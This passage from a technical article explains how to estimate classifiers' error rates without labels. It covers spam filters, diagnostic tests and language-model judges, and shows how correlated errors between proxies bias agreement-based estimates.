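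The three-classifier formula assumes independent errors. When applied to all but the spelling classifier, it gave estimated error rates that were off by 2.82 percentage points on average, and some fell outside the permitted range of 0 to 0.5. Minimising dependence among all four classifiers reduced the average deviation to 0.49 points and ranked the four correctly in every category. With only 50 phrases per category, the deviation was 0.82 points.

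Platanios and colleagues conclude from this comparison that the independence assumption was a poor one, but the two analyses also used different numbers of classifiers. With three classifiers, the least-dependence method gives the same answer as the independence formula whenever that answer is within the permitted range, because independent errors make every term of the sum zero. Without the fourth classifier, the new method could have improved only the cases where the formula gave impossible rates. The fourth classifier was also the only one that used spelling, so its errors may have been less related to those of the others. We therefore can't tell from this experiment how much of the improvement came from the method and how much from the extra information.

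The other test used brain scans of eight people reading a chapter of a novel. Each classifier had to decide which of two passages matched a 40-second recording, using a different feature of the text, such as word length or parts of speech. Across 11 brain regions, the average deviation fell from 10.97 points with four classifiers to 4.36 with eight. But the deviation of a maximum likelihood version rose from 10.60 to 32.02 points with the same increase in classifiers, which Platanios and colleagues attribute to trouble with the numerical search.

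The assumption that errors are as independent as possible is a preference among solutions that fit the agreement rates equally well. Platanios and colleagues call it a soft prior and mention that one could instead prefer the lowest error rates. The preference can be badly wrong. If two classifiers are identical, their shared error rate equals their individual rate e, and the gap e − e² is smallest at e = 0, so the method would estimate both error rates as zero. The good results for noun phrases suggest that the preference suited those classifiers, but a user with no labels can't tell whether it suits others.

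### Scores, several classes and new data

*Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2016) extends the three-classifier method to detailed scores and to more than two classes. The extended method applies to a model that adds up scores from three parts of its input that are conditionally independent given the true class. It estimates the model's average *log loss*, a penalty that grows as the model gives the right answer a lower probability.

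Steinhardt and Liang use only averages of the scores and of their products across two or three parts, much as the formulas above use covariances, because fully describing the distribution of scores would require infinitely many unknowns. They do not assume that the new data resemble the training data, so the method can be used after conditions have changed, provided that the three parts remain conditionally independent.

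With k classes, the mirror problem becomes choosing among all the ways to match k names to k classes. Steinhardt and Liang choose the matching with the lowest loss. This matching is correct if the model's scores are aligned with the right classes on average.

For their test, they built images of handwritten digits from three random pictures of the same digit, taking every third pixel from each. They trained a model on 10,000 of these images, then darkened or brightened the pixels of new images according to each pixel's distance from the centre. The estimated losses were accurate even for strongly altered images. Because they built independence into the images, the test shows that the calculation works when its assumption holds but gives no evidence that real data satisfy that assumption.

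The method can also handle some kinds of dependence. If people write the digit 4 in several styles, the parts of an image may be independent only among 4s of the same style. The method still works if the scores can be made detailed enough to separate the styles. Yes-or-no labels are too coarse for this, so this approach would not help the mail provider with plain and disguised spam.

Steinhardt and Liang leave open whether two independent parts are enough to give an upper bound on the loss. For two yes-or-no classifiers with J above 0, the rectangle of solutions already gives an upper bound on the error rates.

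### When the third classifier resembles one of the others

Suppose the provider has no address information and instead uses a new version of filter A as filter C. It has the same error rates as A. On a random share of messages it gives the same label that A gave, and on the rest it errs independently. B remains conditionally independent of both. With unlimited data, the three-classifier formulas give:

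| Share of labels copied from A | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 25% | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.31 |
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.34 |

The copied labels increase the covariance of A and C, which raises the estimated accuracy of both. B's estimated accuracy falls because it disagrees with two filters that appear excellent. If C copies A completely, the result is the corner of the original rectangle at which A is perfect. The provider would have a single, precise answer but no more information than the first two filters gave. All of these estimates are possible values, so the provider would have no warning that they were wrong.

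The comparison of A with C is still correct, because the ratio J_A/J_C depends only on their covariances with B. To compare A with B, the provider needs a C that resembles neither. A weak filter that uses different evidence may therefore be more useful than an accurate one that works like A.

Detecting the resemblance from labels alone takes at least four classifiers. Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers*, use the fact that if four classifiers A, B, C and D are conditionally independent, then

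c_AC c_BD = c_AB c_CD

If A and C share errors, the left side is usually too large. For each pair of classifiers, Jaffe and colleagues add up the sizes of the differences between the two sides over all choices of the other two classifiers. A high total suggests that the pair is dependent. They tried this on data from a competition to detect DNA mutations, with more than 100 classifiers from different laboratories. The totals revealed groups of strongly dependent classifiers, which the true labels confirmed. But the equation also holds when three or all four classifiers depend on the same source, so the test would not detect four near-copies of one filter.

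## What shared errors do, and bounds that allow for them

With only two filters, the provider usually can't detect dependence from the labels, but can calculate how much a given amount of dependence would distort the estimates. Even conditionally independent filters share some errors by chance, and in the running example they share 20. The estimates go wrong when the filters share more errors than that.

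### How dependence inflates the estimates

As shown earlier, dependence within the classes adds two terms to the covariance of the labels:

c = π(1 − π)J_A J_B + πc_1 + (1 − π)c_0

Here c_1 is the covariance among truly positive items and c_0 the covariance among truly negative items. Only the first term depends on how good the proxies are. *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests* (Dendukuri and Joseph, 2001) gives limits on c_1 and c_0. For positive dependence, c_1 can't exceed the smaller sensitivity minus s_A s_B, which is 0.08 for the two filters. The same rule applied to false positive rates also limits c_0 to 0.08.

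Suppose c_1 and c_0 are both 0.03, a correlation of 0.25 within each class. Each filter makes as many errors as before, but more of them coincide. The number of spam messages that both filters miss rises from 6 to 15, and the number of good messages that both wrongly flag rises from 14 to 35. Agreement rises from 0.74 to 0.80, and the covariance rises from 0.1008 to 0.1308. A provider who knows that 30% of the mail is spam would divide the covariance by 0.21 and estimate J_A J_B as 0.62 instead of 0.48. The geometric mean of the two J's (the square root of their product) rises from 0.69 to 0.79, although neither filter has improved.

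The other methods are also affected:

| Method | A, independent | A, dependent | B, independent | B, dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Prevalence known, equal J | 0.855 | 0.895 | 0.839 | 0.879 |
| Equal errors in both classes | 0.90 | 0.947 | 0.80 | 0.835 |
| Two populations (Hui–Walter) | 0.90 | 0.947 | 0.80 | 0.835 |
| B's error rates known | 0.90 | impossible (s_A = 1.07) | assumed | assumed |

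Only the last method gives any warning. Even the rectangle of solutions, which assumes only conditional independence and positivity, can exclude the true value. For the dependent filters, it puts the mean error between 0.10 and 0.137, but the true mean error is 0.15.

Pamela Vacek examined the effect of dependence on the Hui–Walter method in 1985. The method extends a line through the two groups until the covariance reaches zero. With positive dependence, the covariance is still above zero when the mail is all spam or all good, so the method extends the line too far at both ends. It therefore overestimates the sensitivities and underestimates the false positive rates.

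### When one proxy is the reference

Scoring one proxy against another makes it look worse than it is if their errors are unrelated, but shared errors can make it look better than it is. Obradović credits Peter Deneef with showing both effects in a study of rapid tests for streptococcal throat infection, which researchers score against throat cultures. Deneef (1987), in *Evaluating Rapid Tests for Streptococcal Pharyngitis*, adds that a culture can be accurate enough to diagnose patients but not to evaluate another test.

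The bias can be large. In *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999) cite Paul Valenstein's hypothetical example of a test whose sensitivity is 98% but appears to be 67.1%. In *Evaluating diagnostic tests with imperfect standards*, Valenstein (1990) says that the direction of such distortions is predictable and that they can be considerable even when the standard is highly accurate. According to Obradović, Valenstein found that highly correlated errors make a test look more accurate than it is and that slightly correlated errors can bias the result in either direction, but he did not define "highly correlated".

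For overall accuracy, the agreement identity implies that agreement with B overstates A's accuracy if A repeats more than half of B's errors, and understates it if A repeats fewer. The dependent filters share 50 errors. These are a quarter of B's 200 errors, so agreement understates A's accuracy by 0.10. They are exactly half of A's 100 errors, so agreement equals B's accuracy. If the filters shared more errors, agreement would overstate B's accuracy.

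No such simple rule holds for sensitivity and specificity. Hawkins and colleagues show that the bias in each depends on how the reference's errors fall among the four cells of the table, and that opposite errors can cancel. We can therefore predict the direction of the bias only if we already know how the errors overlap.

### Why rare classes are fragile

Dividing the covariance formula by π(1 − π) shows what happens when the provider knows the prevalence but ignores dependence:

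c / [π(1 − π)] = J_A J_B + c_1/(1 − π) + c_0/π

The covariance among good messages is divided by the share of spam. If 1% of mail is spam, any c_0 is multiplied by 100.

Suppose the filters' errors are independent on spam but slightly correlated on good mail, with a c_0 of 0.005 and a correlation of 0.04. The share of good mail that both filters wrongly flag then rises from 2% to 2.5%, or about five more messages in every thousand. Agreement rises only from 0.74 to 0.75, but the estimated product of the J's rises from 0.48 to 0.98, and their geometric mean from 0.69 to about 0.99.

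A careful provider could catch this mistake from the filters' flag rates. Filter A flags 10.8% of the mail when only 1% is spam, so its J can't be above 0.90, and the same reasoning limits B's J to 0.80. But a c_0 of 0.0024 would give a geometric mean of 0.85, which is just within those limits, so the provider couldn't catch that error this way.

Dependence of this size can easily arise. Suppose a tenth of good mail is newsletters, and each filter's false positive rate is 30 percentage points higher on newsletters than on other good mail. Even if the filters err independently within each group, c_0 is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0081.

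The best protection is a very low false positive rate, because c_0 can't exceed the smaller of the two filters' false positive rates. If each filter wrongly flagged only one good message in 1,000, shared errors on good mail would add at most 0.10 to the estimated product at 1% spam, even if both filters flagged exactly the same messages. When positives are the common class, shared misses cause the problem instead.

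A third classifier does not remove the problem. Corrada-Emmanuel calculates that a small dependence between the classifiers' errors on negative items causes an error in the three-classifier estimate that is inversely proportional to the third classifier's πJ. As positives become rare, πJ approaches zero however good that classifier is, so the same dependence causes a larger error.

Torrance (1994), in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, simulated the effect with three observers. Two of them made dependent errors and had error rates of 25% in both classes, while the third erred independently 10% of the time. The estimated miss rates, averaged over simulations, were:

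| True prevalence | Dependence (share of the simulated maximum) | Dependent observers (true rate 25%) | Independent observer (true rate 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 25% | 14% |
| 5% | Half | 1% | 36% |
| 5% | Full | 0% | 46% |
| 40% | None | 25% | 10% |
| 40% | Half | 21% | 17% |
| 40% | Full | 17% | 21% |

At 5% prevalence, half the maximum dependence was enough to make the two worse observers look almost perfect at finding cases and the best one look poor. At 40% prevalence, half the maximum dependence left the observers' ranking correct.

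### Models that fit equally well and disagree

One response is to include dependence in the model, which Dendukuri and Joseph do in two ways. One model gives c_1 and c_0 their own prior distributions. The other gives each patient a hidden "intensity", such as the severity of an infection, that makes a positive result more or less likely on both tests. A heavy infection puts more parasites in a stool sample, which makes them easier to see under a microscope, and it may also affect a blood test.

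Both models have more unknowns than two tests can determine, so the estimates depend on the prior however large the sample is. The models correct for the dependence if the analyst knows it precisely, but otherwise the intervals usually become wider.

If 30% of messages are spam, the provider's original table is consistent with two filters that have accuracies of 0.90 and 0.80 and no dependence. It is also consistent with two filters that flag messages without regard to whether they are spam and have accuracies of 0.56 and 0.55. In the second case, c_1 and c_0 are both 0.1008 and account for the entire covariance.

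With more proxies, an analyst can estimate some of the dependence between their errors, but must assume what form it takes. According to the US National Institutes of Health, *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (Albert and Dodd, 2004) showed that the error rates estimated by such models are sensitive to the assumed form, and that it is generally nearly impossible to tell competing models apart.

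It is easy to construct an exact case. Suppose 20% of mail looks like typical spam, 60% looks like typical good mail and 20% is borderline. Every filter flags 95% of the first group, 5% of the second and 40% of the borderline group, and the filters err independently within each group. With enough filters, the provider could work out the size of each group and how often the filters flag it. The labels would not show whether the borderline messages are spam:

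| Borderline messages | Prevalence | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Accuracy of each filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All spam | 0.40 | 0.675 | 0.05 | 0.84 |
| All good | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.1375 | 0.88 |

Both rows predict the same frequency for every combination of labels, for any number of filters and any amount of mail. The filters are dependent only among spam in the first row and only among good mail in the second. Analysts have to choose between such assumptions whenever they model dependence, and this choice has received little research, according to *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*.

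A good fit is therefore weak evidence for independence. *MetaBayesDTA*, a paper on software for combining studies of test accuracy, gives an example with IQCODE, a questionnaire used to screen for dementia. A model that assumed independence fitted the data satisfactorily, but a model that allowed for dependence fitted better and gave lower estimates of both sensitivity (0.89) and specificity (0.71). An analyst who had fitted only the first model would have had no reason to doubt it.

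Papers disagree about how much shared errors matter in practice. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives the three-test estimates and concludes that they "clearly have no basis" when conditional independence fails. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) simulates a hidden patient characteristic that affects both tests, and finds that ignoring the resulting dependence generally causes little bias, even when the characteristic has a moderate effect.

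The arithmetic of hidden groups helps to explain the second result. If a share w of the items in a class belongs to a hidden group, and the two proxies' flag rates differ by Δ_A and Δ_B between that group and the rest, then independence within each group gives a covariance of

w(1 − w)Δ_A Δ_B

Since w(1 − w) is at most 0.25, differences of 20 percentage points produce a covariance of at most 0.01. A covariance of that size does limited harm when both classes are common, but it can exceed the part of the covariance that reflects accuracy when one class is rare, as with the newsletters.

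### Bounds that need no independence

Obradović's method allows any form of dependence instead of modelling it. Given the error rates of one proxy, the reference, it finds every sensitivity and specificity of the other proxy that fits the table.

In Obradović's example, the reference has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9. Out of 1,000 people, both tests are positive for 450, both are negative for 450, only the reference is positive for 50, and only the other test is positive for 50. The reference is positive for 500 people in total, and its error rates imply that 500 are ill, so it must have detected 450 of the ill, missed 50, and wrongly flagged 50 healthy people.

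The new test is positive for 450 of the 500 people the reference flagged. At most 50 of these can be healthy, so between 400 and 450 are ill. It is also positive for 50 of the people the reference cleared, and any number of these could be ill. So the new test finds between 400 and 500 of the 500 ill people, and its sensitivity is between 0.8 and 1.

Specificity rises with sensitivity, because the new test is positive for 500 people in total and each additional ill person it finds means one fewer false positive. The possible pairs of sensitivity and specificity form a line from (0.8, 0.8) to (1, 1). At (0.8, 0.8), the new test repeats every error of the reference and adds 100 of its own. The new test is right whenever the two disagree if the true pair is (1, 1). The correction that assumes conditional independence would give (1, 1) as its estimate, which means a perfect new test.

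A further assumption can narrow the range. In Obradović's terms, a test has a *tendency to wrongly agree* if it is at least as likely to repeat an error by the reference as to avoid it. If this holds for ill people, the new test finds at most 25 of the 50 that the reference missed, and the top of the range falls to 0.95. If it also holds for healthy people, the top falls to 0.9, which is the agreement rate. As before, agreement can't be below a test's accuracy when the test repeats at least half of the reference's errors.

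For the spam filters, suppose the provider knows that B has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2. Without assuming independence, the original table limits A's sensitivity to between 0.30 and 0.97 and its accuracy to between 0.54 and 0.94. The accuracy limits are the agreement rate plus or minus B's error rate, so the method is most useful when the reference is already good. Assuming that the filters tend to wrongly agree in both classes would lower the upper limit to 0.74, which excludes A's true accuracy of 0.90. That assumption is false here because A repeats only 20 of B's 200 errors, so making it requires a reason specific to the two proxies.

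### The BinaxNOW reanalysis

Obradović's estimates for the BinaxNOW antigen test, mentioned earlier, come from these bounds. The main study compared the test with PCR in 460 people within seven days of their first symptoms:

| | PCR positive | PCR negative |
|---|---|---|
| **Antigen positive** | 99 | 5 |
| **Antigen negative** | 18 | 338 |

The antigen test missed 18 of the 117 people who were positive by PCR, which gives the apparent false negative rate of 15.4%. Obradović assumes that PCR has no false positives and finds 90% of infections. The 117 positives then imply 130 infections, of which PCR missed 13. The antigen test found at least 99 of the 130 infections and at most 104, because only five people were positive by antigen test but negative by PCR. Its actual false negative rate is therefore between 26/130 and 31/130, or 20% to 23.9%.

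Obradović also assumes a tendency to wrongly agree among infected people, because a swab from a place with no virus will probably test negative on both tests. The assumption changes nothing in this study, since five is already fewer than half of 13, but in a separate study of 877 people without symptoms it narrows the range from 28.8–38.1% to 33.1–38.1%.

Earlier bounds from Thibodeau (1981) assume a positive correlation between the two tests and a reference no less accurate than the new test. On the main study's data, they allow a false negative rate as low as the apparent 15.4%. Ignoring sampling error, Obradović's bounds exclude a rate that low. They also put the highest possible sensitivity at 80%, the minimum estimated sensitivity that US regulators had required for emergency authorisation.

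The conclusion depends on how accurate PCR is assumed to be. If its sensitivity could be anywhere from 80% to 90%, the range for the antigen test's false negative rate widens to 20–32.3%. If PCR also wrongly flagged 1% of uninfected people, a sensitivity of 90% would give 17.7–24.3%, still above the apparent rate. Obradović reports that the apparent rate understates the true rate for any PCR sensitivity below 100%, but this assumes that the two tests tend to wrongly agree. If PCR found 97% of infections and the antigen test found all the rest, the true false negative rate would be 14.9%, below the apparent rate.

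### Running a sensitivity analysis

Obradović's bounds allow for every possible form of dependence, including extreme ones that the provider may have good reason to rule out. A sensitivity analysis instead asks how the estimate changes over a plausible range of c_1 and c_0. It has four steps:

1. Choose a method that supplies the prevalence, either directly or through one proxy's known error rates.
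2. Choose a lowest and highest plausible value for c_1 and for c_0.
3. For each combination, replace the observed covariance c with c − πc_1 − (1 − π)c_0 and recompute the accuracies.
4. Discard combinations that give a rate outside 0 to 1 or exceed the limits on c_1 and c_0, then report the range of the remaining estimates.

The second step takes the most judgement. The formula for hidden groups converts a guess about difficult items into a covariance. In the earlier spam example, a third of the spam was disguised, and the filters' sensitivities were 30 and 60 percentage points lower on it, so c_1 was 0.04. Knowledge of how the proxies work can also narrow the range. *Bayesian analysis and classification of two Enzyme-Linked Immunosorbent Assay (ELISA) tests* (Zhang, Chaloner and colleagues, 2010) studies two blood tests that miss an antibody when something blocks the site where it binds.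 The laboratory runs the tests on separate plates, so Zhang and colleagues treat blocking in one test as independent of blocking in the other. For proxies whose misses arise independently like this, a c_1 near zero would be reasonable.

Suppose the provider uses the original table, knows B's error rates, and considers values up to 0.04 for c_1 and 0.02 for c_0 plausible. The estimated accuracy of A is then 0.90 − c_1 − 2.33c_0:

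| | c_0 = 0 | c_0 = 0.01 | c_0 = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **c_1 = 0** | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| **c_1 = 0.02** | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| **c_1 = 0.04** | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.81 |

The provider would report an accuracy between 0.81 and 0.90. This range is much narrower than the range of 0.54 to 0.94 that allows for any dependence, and the reader can see which assumption narrowed it. The same calculation shows how much dependence would change a conclusion. B's known error rates give it an accuracy of 0.80, so A remains the better filter throughout the table. A and B would be equally accurate if c_1 and c_0 were both 0.03.

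The analysis is much less useful at 1% spam. With no dependence, A's estimated sensitivity is 0.90. A c_0 of 0.0048 would account for the whole covariance and lower that estimate to 0.108, which is A's flag rate across all mail. A's estimated accuracy would barely change, from 0.90 to 0.88, so a provider who reported only accuracy would not notice that the filter might be useless.

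## Using language models as the two proxies

A sensitivity analysis needs a plausible range for c_1 and c_0, the covariances of the labels within each true class. The mail provider has to guess that range, but researchers have measured how often language models' errors coincide. The usual task is grading, in which a language model, called a judge, reads a question and an answer and labels the answer correct or incorrect. The positive items are then the correct answers, and the prevalence is the accuracy of the system that wrote the answers. A developer without human labels might compare the labels from two different judges or from two runs of one judge.

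*AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, gives a real example of two such proxies. On 300 answers with human labels, the judge Qwen3-32B was 92.67% accurate, and it agreed with a second judge, GPT-5.4, on 92.8% of them. By the agreement identity, GPT-5.4's accuracy could be anything from 85.5% to 99.9%. Because the agreement rate almost equals Qwen3-32B's accuracy, Qwen3-32B must also have been wrong on about half of the answers GPT-5.4 misjudged, however many there were. Under conditional independence, agreement could be that high only if GPT-5.4 were practically perfect (assuming that Qwen3-32B is right more than half the time in each class), so a developer who assumed independence would estimate that GPT-5.4 made no mistakes.

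### Repeated runs of one model

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a second run can produce a different classification. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, first posted in October 2025 and since revised, Yichi Zhang and Ignacio Martinez of Google examine how useful repeated runs are.

The simplest model treats the runs as independent within each class. In every run, the judge accepts any correct answer with probability s and any incorrect answer with probability f. The number k of acceptances in N runs then follows a mixture of two binomial distributions:

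P(k) = π Bin(k; N, s) + (1 − π) Bin(k; N, f)

Here Bin(k; N, s) is the probability of k successes in N independent tries that each succeed with probability s. The model's three unknowns are π, s and f. Since the runs are interchangeable, the data reduce to the frequency of each count from 0 to N, which gives N free numbers. Two runs give only two, which is why the model needs at least three runs, as mentioned earlier.

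The weak point is the assumption that all answers in a class are equally hard. Suppose f is 0.1. The judge might have an independent 10% chance of accepting each incorrect answer in each run, so 1% of the incorrect answers would pass both runs. Or a tenth of the incorrect answers might be so persuasive that the judge always accepts them, while it never accepts the others. Then 10% would pass both runs, and the second run would add no information.

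Zhang and Martinez allow for everything between these extremes with a *beta-binomial* model. Each answer has its own acceptance probability, drawn from a beta distribution with mean s for correct answers and f for incorrect ones. One extra parameter, the intraclass correlation ρ, sets how widely these probabilities vary. At ρ = 0 they are all equal within a class, which is the simple model. As ρ approaches 1, the judge either always accepts or always rejects a given answer. If it has accepted an incorrect answer once, the probability that it accepts the same answer again is

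f + ρ(1 − f)

With f = 0.1 and ρ = 0.7, this is 0.73. In the earlier notation, c_0 is ρf(1 − f) and c_1 is ρs(1 − s). N runs are equivalent to only N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ] independent runs, a number that never exceeds 1/ρ.

With ρ unknown there are four unknowns, so at least four runs are necessary, and sometimes even four leave two solutions. Zhang and Martinez found a pair of settings that produce exactly the same counts over four runs:

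| Setting | π | s | f | ρ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.875 |
| Second | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

A fifth run would distinguish them. Zhang and Martinez prove that five runs are enough for almost all values of the unknowns. If ρ = 1, no number of runs is enough, because every run repeats the first.

A developer with only two runs of the judge learns little about its accuracy. If half the answers are correct and the judge has s = 0.9, f = 0.15 and ρ = 0.7, its error rate is 12.5%, but the two runs agree on 93.5% of the answers. From that agreement rate, the co-validation formula gives a minimum error rate of 3.4%.

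### Testing the repeated-run models against human labels

Zhang and Martinez tested both models on 250 answers to reasoning questions. Of these, 150 came from a set with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, and 100 came from a harder set. Seven open-weight language models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, judged each answer ten times under each of three prompts, for 52,500 judgments in all. Two prompts included a reference answer and the third did not. Treating the two sets separately gives 42 combinations of judge, prompt and set.

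On the balanced set, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten runs were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. More runs would hardly help. For the most repetitive judge under the standard prompt, twenty runs would be equivalent to 1.123 independent ones, compared with 1.116 for ten. Larger judges were not noticeably less repetitive than small ones. One prompt asked the judges to rate each question's difficulty, but their ratings explained at most 35% of the extra variation between answers.

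In all 42 combinations, the simple model's 95% interval for the false positive rate missed the value from the human labels, and the model overestimated J, by a median of 0.31. When ρ is high, most answers get either ten acceptances or none. If the runs were independent, as the simple model assumes, only a very accurate judge could produce this pattern, so the model's estimates of both error rates move towards zero.

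The beta-binomial model did much better. On the balanced set, its 95% intervals for prevalence and for the false positive rate each contained the true value about 90% of the time, partly because the intervals were wide. Those for the false positive rate had an average width of 0.53, about half the possible range. On the harder set, the intervals for the false positive rate contained the true value only 57% of the time. Most of these failures came from judges that had no reference answer and a J of 0 or below, for which the model's assumptions are false.

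The accuracy of the estimates depended heavily on J:

| True J of the judge | Combinations | Average error in the prevalence | Average error in J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 14 | 0.335 | 0.620 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 5 | 0.120 | 0.161 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 13 | 0.046 | 0.105 |
| Above 0.8 | 10 | 0.027 | 0.101 |

For good judges, the model estimated the share of correct answers well but was less successful at estimating how good the judges were. In the last row, the two error rates add up to less than 0.2, so misestimating their sum by 0.10 is a large mistake.

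Simulations showed the same weakness. With a true J of 0.75, ten runs and a ρ of 0.75, the beta-binomial model overestimated J by 0.10 on average, and its 95% intervals contained the true sum of the error rates only 56% of the time. At a ρ of 0.90, the bias rose to 0.19 and coverage fell to 36%. Six of the seven real judges had a ρ above 0.7 under the standard prompt on the balanced set, so this range matters in practice.

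### How often different models make the same mistake

Two models from different companies may still make correlated errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. If they had picked among the wrong options at random, the figures would have been 13% and 33%.

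Multiple-choice questions normally offer some protection against shared errors, because two wrong answers can differ. Suppose two models are both wrong on 20% of four-option questions. If their wrong answers were random, they would match on 6.7% of all questions. At Helm's average rate they match on 12%, and anyone who treated matching answers as correct would be wrong about all of those. Yes-or-no verdicts lack this protection because two wrong verdicts always match.

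Errors overlapped more between models with shared origins and between more accurate models. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, other things being equal, the errors of two models matched about 7 percentage points more often if they came from the same company and about 8 points more often if they had the same base architecture. On Helm, sharing a company added 2 points. When two models were each one standard deviation more accurate than average, their errors matched about 13 points more often.

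Kim and colleagues also used some of the models as answer keys for the others. Each key tended to overstate the accuracy of weaker models, often more so for models from the same company as the key, and to understate the accuracy of stronger ones. These are the two biases of a fallible reference described earlier.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. Their index, CAPA, has the same form as Cohen's kappa but defines observed and expected agreement differently. Observed agreement is the probability that two models choose the same option, computed from the probabilities each assigns to the options. Expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies would reach. Calculating it requires the correct answers, so a developer without labels can't use CAPA to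 check whether two judges are independent. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions increased similarity only slightly, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

They also had nine judges grade free-text answers from 39 models without a reference answer. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after adjusting for those models' accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

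Studies from 2026 measure the correlation between errors directly, scoring each error as 1 and each correct response as 0. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) did this for 15 models on a mixture of benchmarks and on the harder MMLU-Pro. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine judges from seven model families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The gold label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models assess true and false claims. For the comparison by family, they used *probes*, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations.

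| Task | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed benchmarks | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Sentence pairs | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| True or false claims, first type of probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| True or false claims, second type of probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |

Choosing judges from different families therefore removes only a small part of the correlation. The three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel all paired judges from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Having the judges reason step by step before answering raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

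The models' errors are correlated even within a single class. The correlation therefore can't be explained by both judges finding one class harder, which, as shown earlier, can correlate errors even under conditional independence. When Kohli separated the items by gold label, the average correlation within each class was still between about 0.34 and 0.48. Gorbett and colleagues measured errors only on false claims, so their correlations already describe a single class. They used the models' written verdicts, adjusted so that the models accepted as many claims as the first type of probe did. On average, two models both accepted 13.3% of false claims, compared with the 9.3% expected if their errors were independent. The difference, 0.040, directly measures c_0, and the corresponding correlation was 0.25.

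The earlier example of dependent spam filters used the same correlation. At a correlation of 0.4, which is more typical of the values in the table, the method that assumes equal errors in both classes would estimate the filters' accuracies at 0.97 and 0.85 instead of their true values of 0.90 and 0.80.

The overlap also weakens the one limit that needs no assumptions, which is that the mean error is at least half the disagreement rate. If two judges have the same error rate e and a correlation r between their errors, then

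d/2 = e(1 − e)(1 − r)

If each model has an error rate of e = 0.1 and their errors have a correlation of r = 0.4, half the disagreement rate is 0.054, about half the true error rate. As models improve, e falls and r appears to rise, so disagreement would reveal a shrinking share of the remaining errors.

A developer can't assume that a new pair of judges will have the average correlation. Among the pairs of probes that Gorbett and colleagues studied, the share of false claims that both accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29%. Pairing probes from different families did not reliably reduce this share. It lowered the average from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of probe and raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with the other.

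Adding more judges has limited value for the same reason. Kohli calculates that nine judges with an average correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, using the same formula as for repeated runs. All nine agreed on 319 of the sentence pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of those. Such mistakes would have been very rare if the judges' errors were independent. Pairwise correlations can understate the problem. Chen gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 failed on 5.2% of them (17 of 330), while a statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. The rate is uncertain with so few failures, but it suggests that some problems make all the models fail together.

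### Checking label-free estimates against labels

Gorbett and colleagues also tested Dawid and Skene's method, which assumes conditional independence. They estimated each model's error rate from all the models' verdicts, then used labels to count the errors each pair shared. If a pair's shared error rate is above the lower of its two estimates, that estimate must be too low, because two models can't share more errors than the better one makes. With the models' written verdicts, this happened for 51 of 78 pairs on film reviews, 39 of 105 on a test of whether one text implies another, and 33 of 91 on questions about a passage. It happened for only 9 of 105 pairs on short factual statements, where most models shared few errors. The check detects only large underestimates, so the estimates for pairs that passed may still have been inaccurate.

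Kohli also used this method to combine the nine judges' verdicts into one label per item. Compared with a majority vote, it raised accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5% on one dataset, lowered it from 72.0% to 70.7% on another, and made almost no difference on the remaining two. The best single judge was more accurate than the combined labels on all four, but a developer would need gold labels to identify that judge.

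Some developers instead use reliability statistics, which also require no labels. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) examined one of these, KR-20, which measures how strongly the verdicts on different checklist items correlate. Zhu wrote 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten elements that the answer might contain. Because Zhu chose which elements went into each answer, the gold verdicts had no errors. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the answers and gave usable verdicts for 180 of them.

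KR-20 was 0.5223 on the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 on the gold verdicts. A perfect judge would have scored about the same, so a value of 0.52 does not show that the judge was mediocre. The judge still made errors despite the close match. It accepted 10.4% of the absent elements, though it rejected only 0.1% of the present ones.
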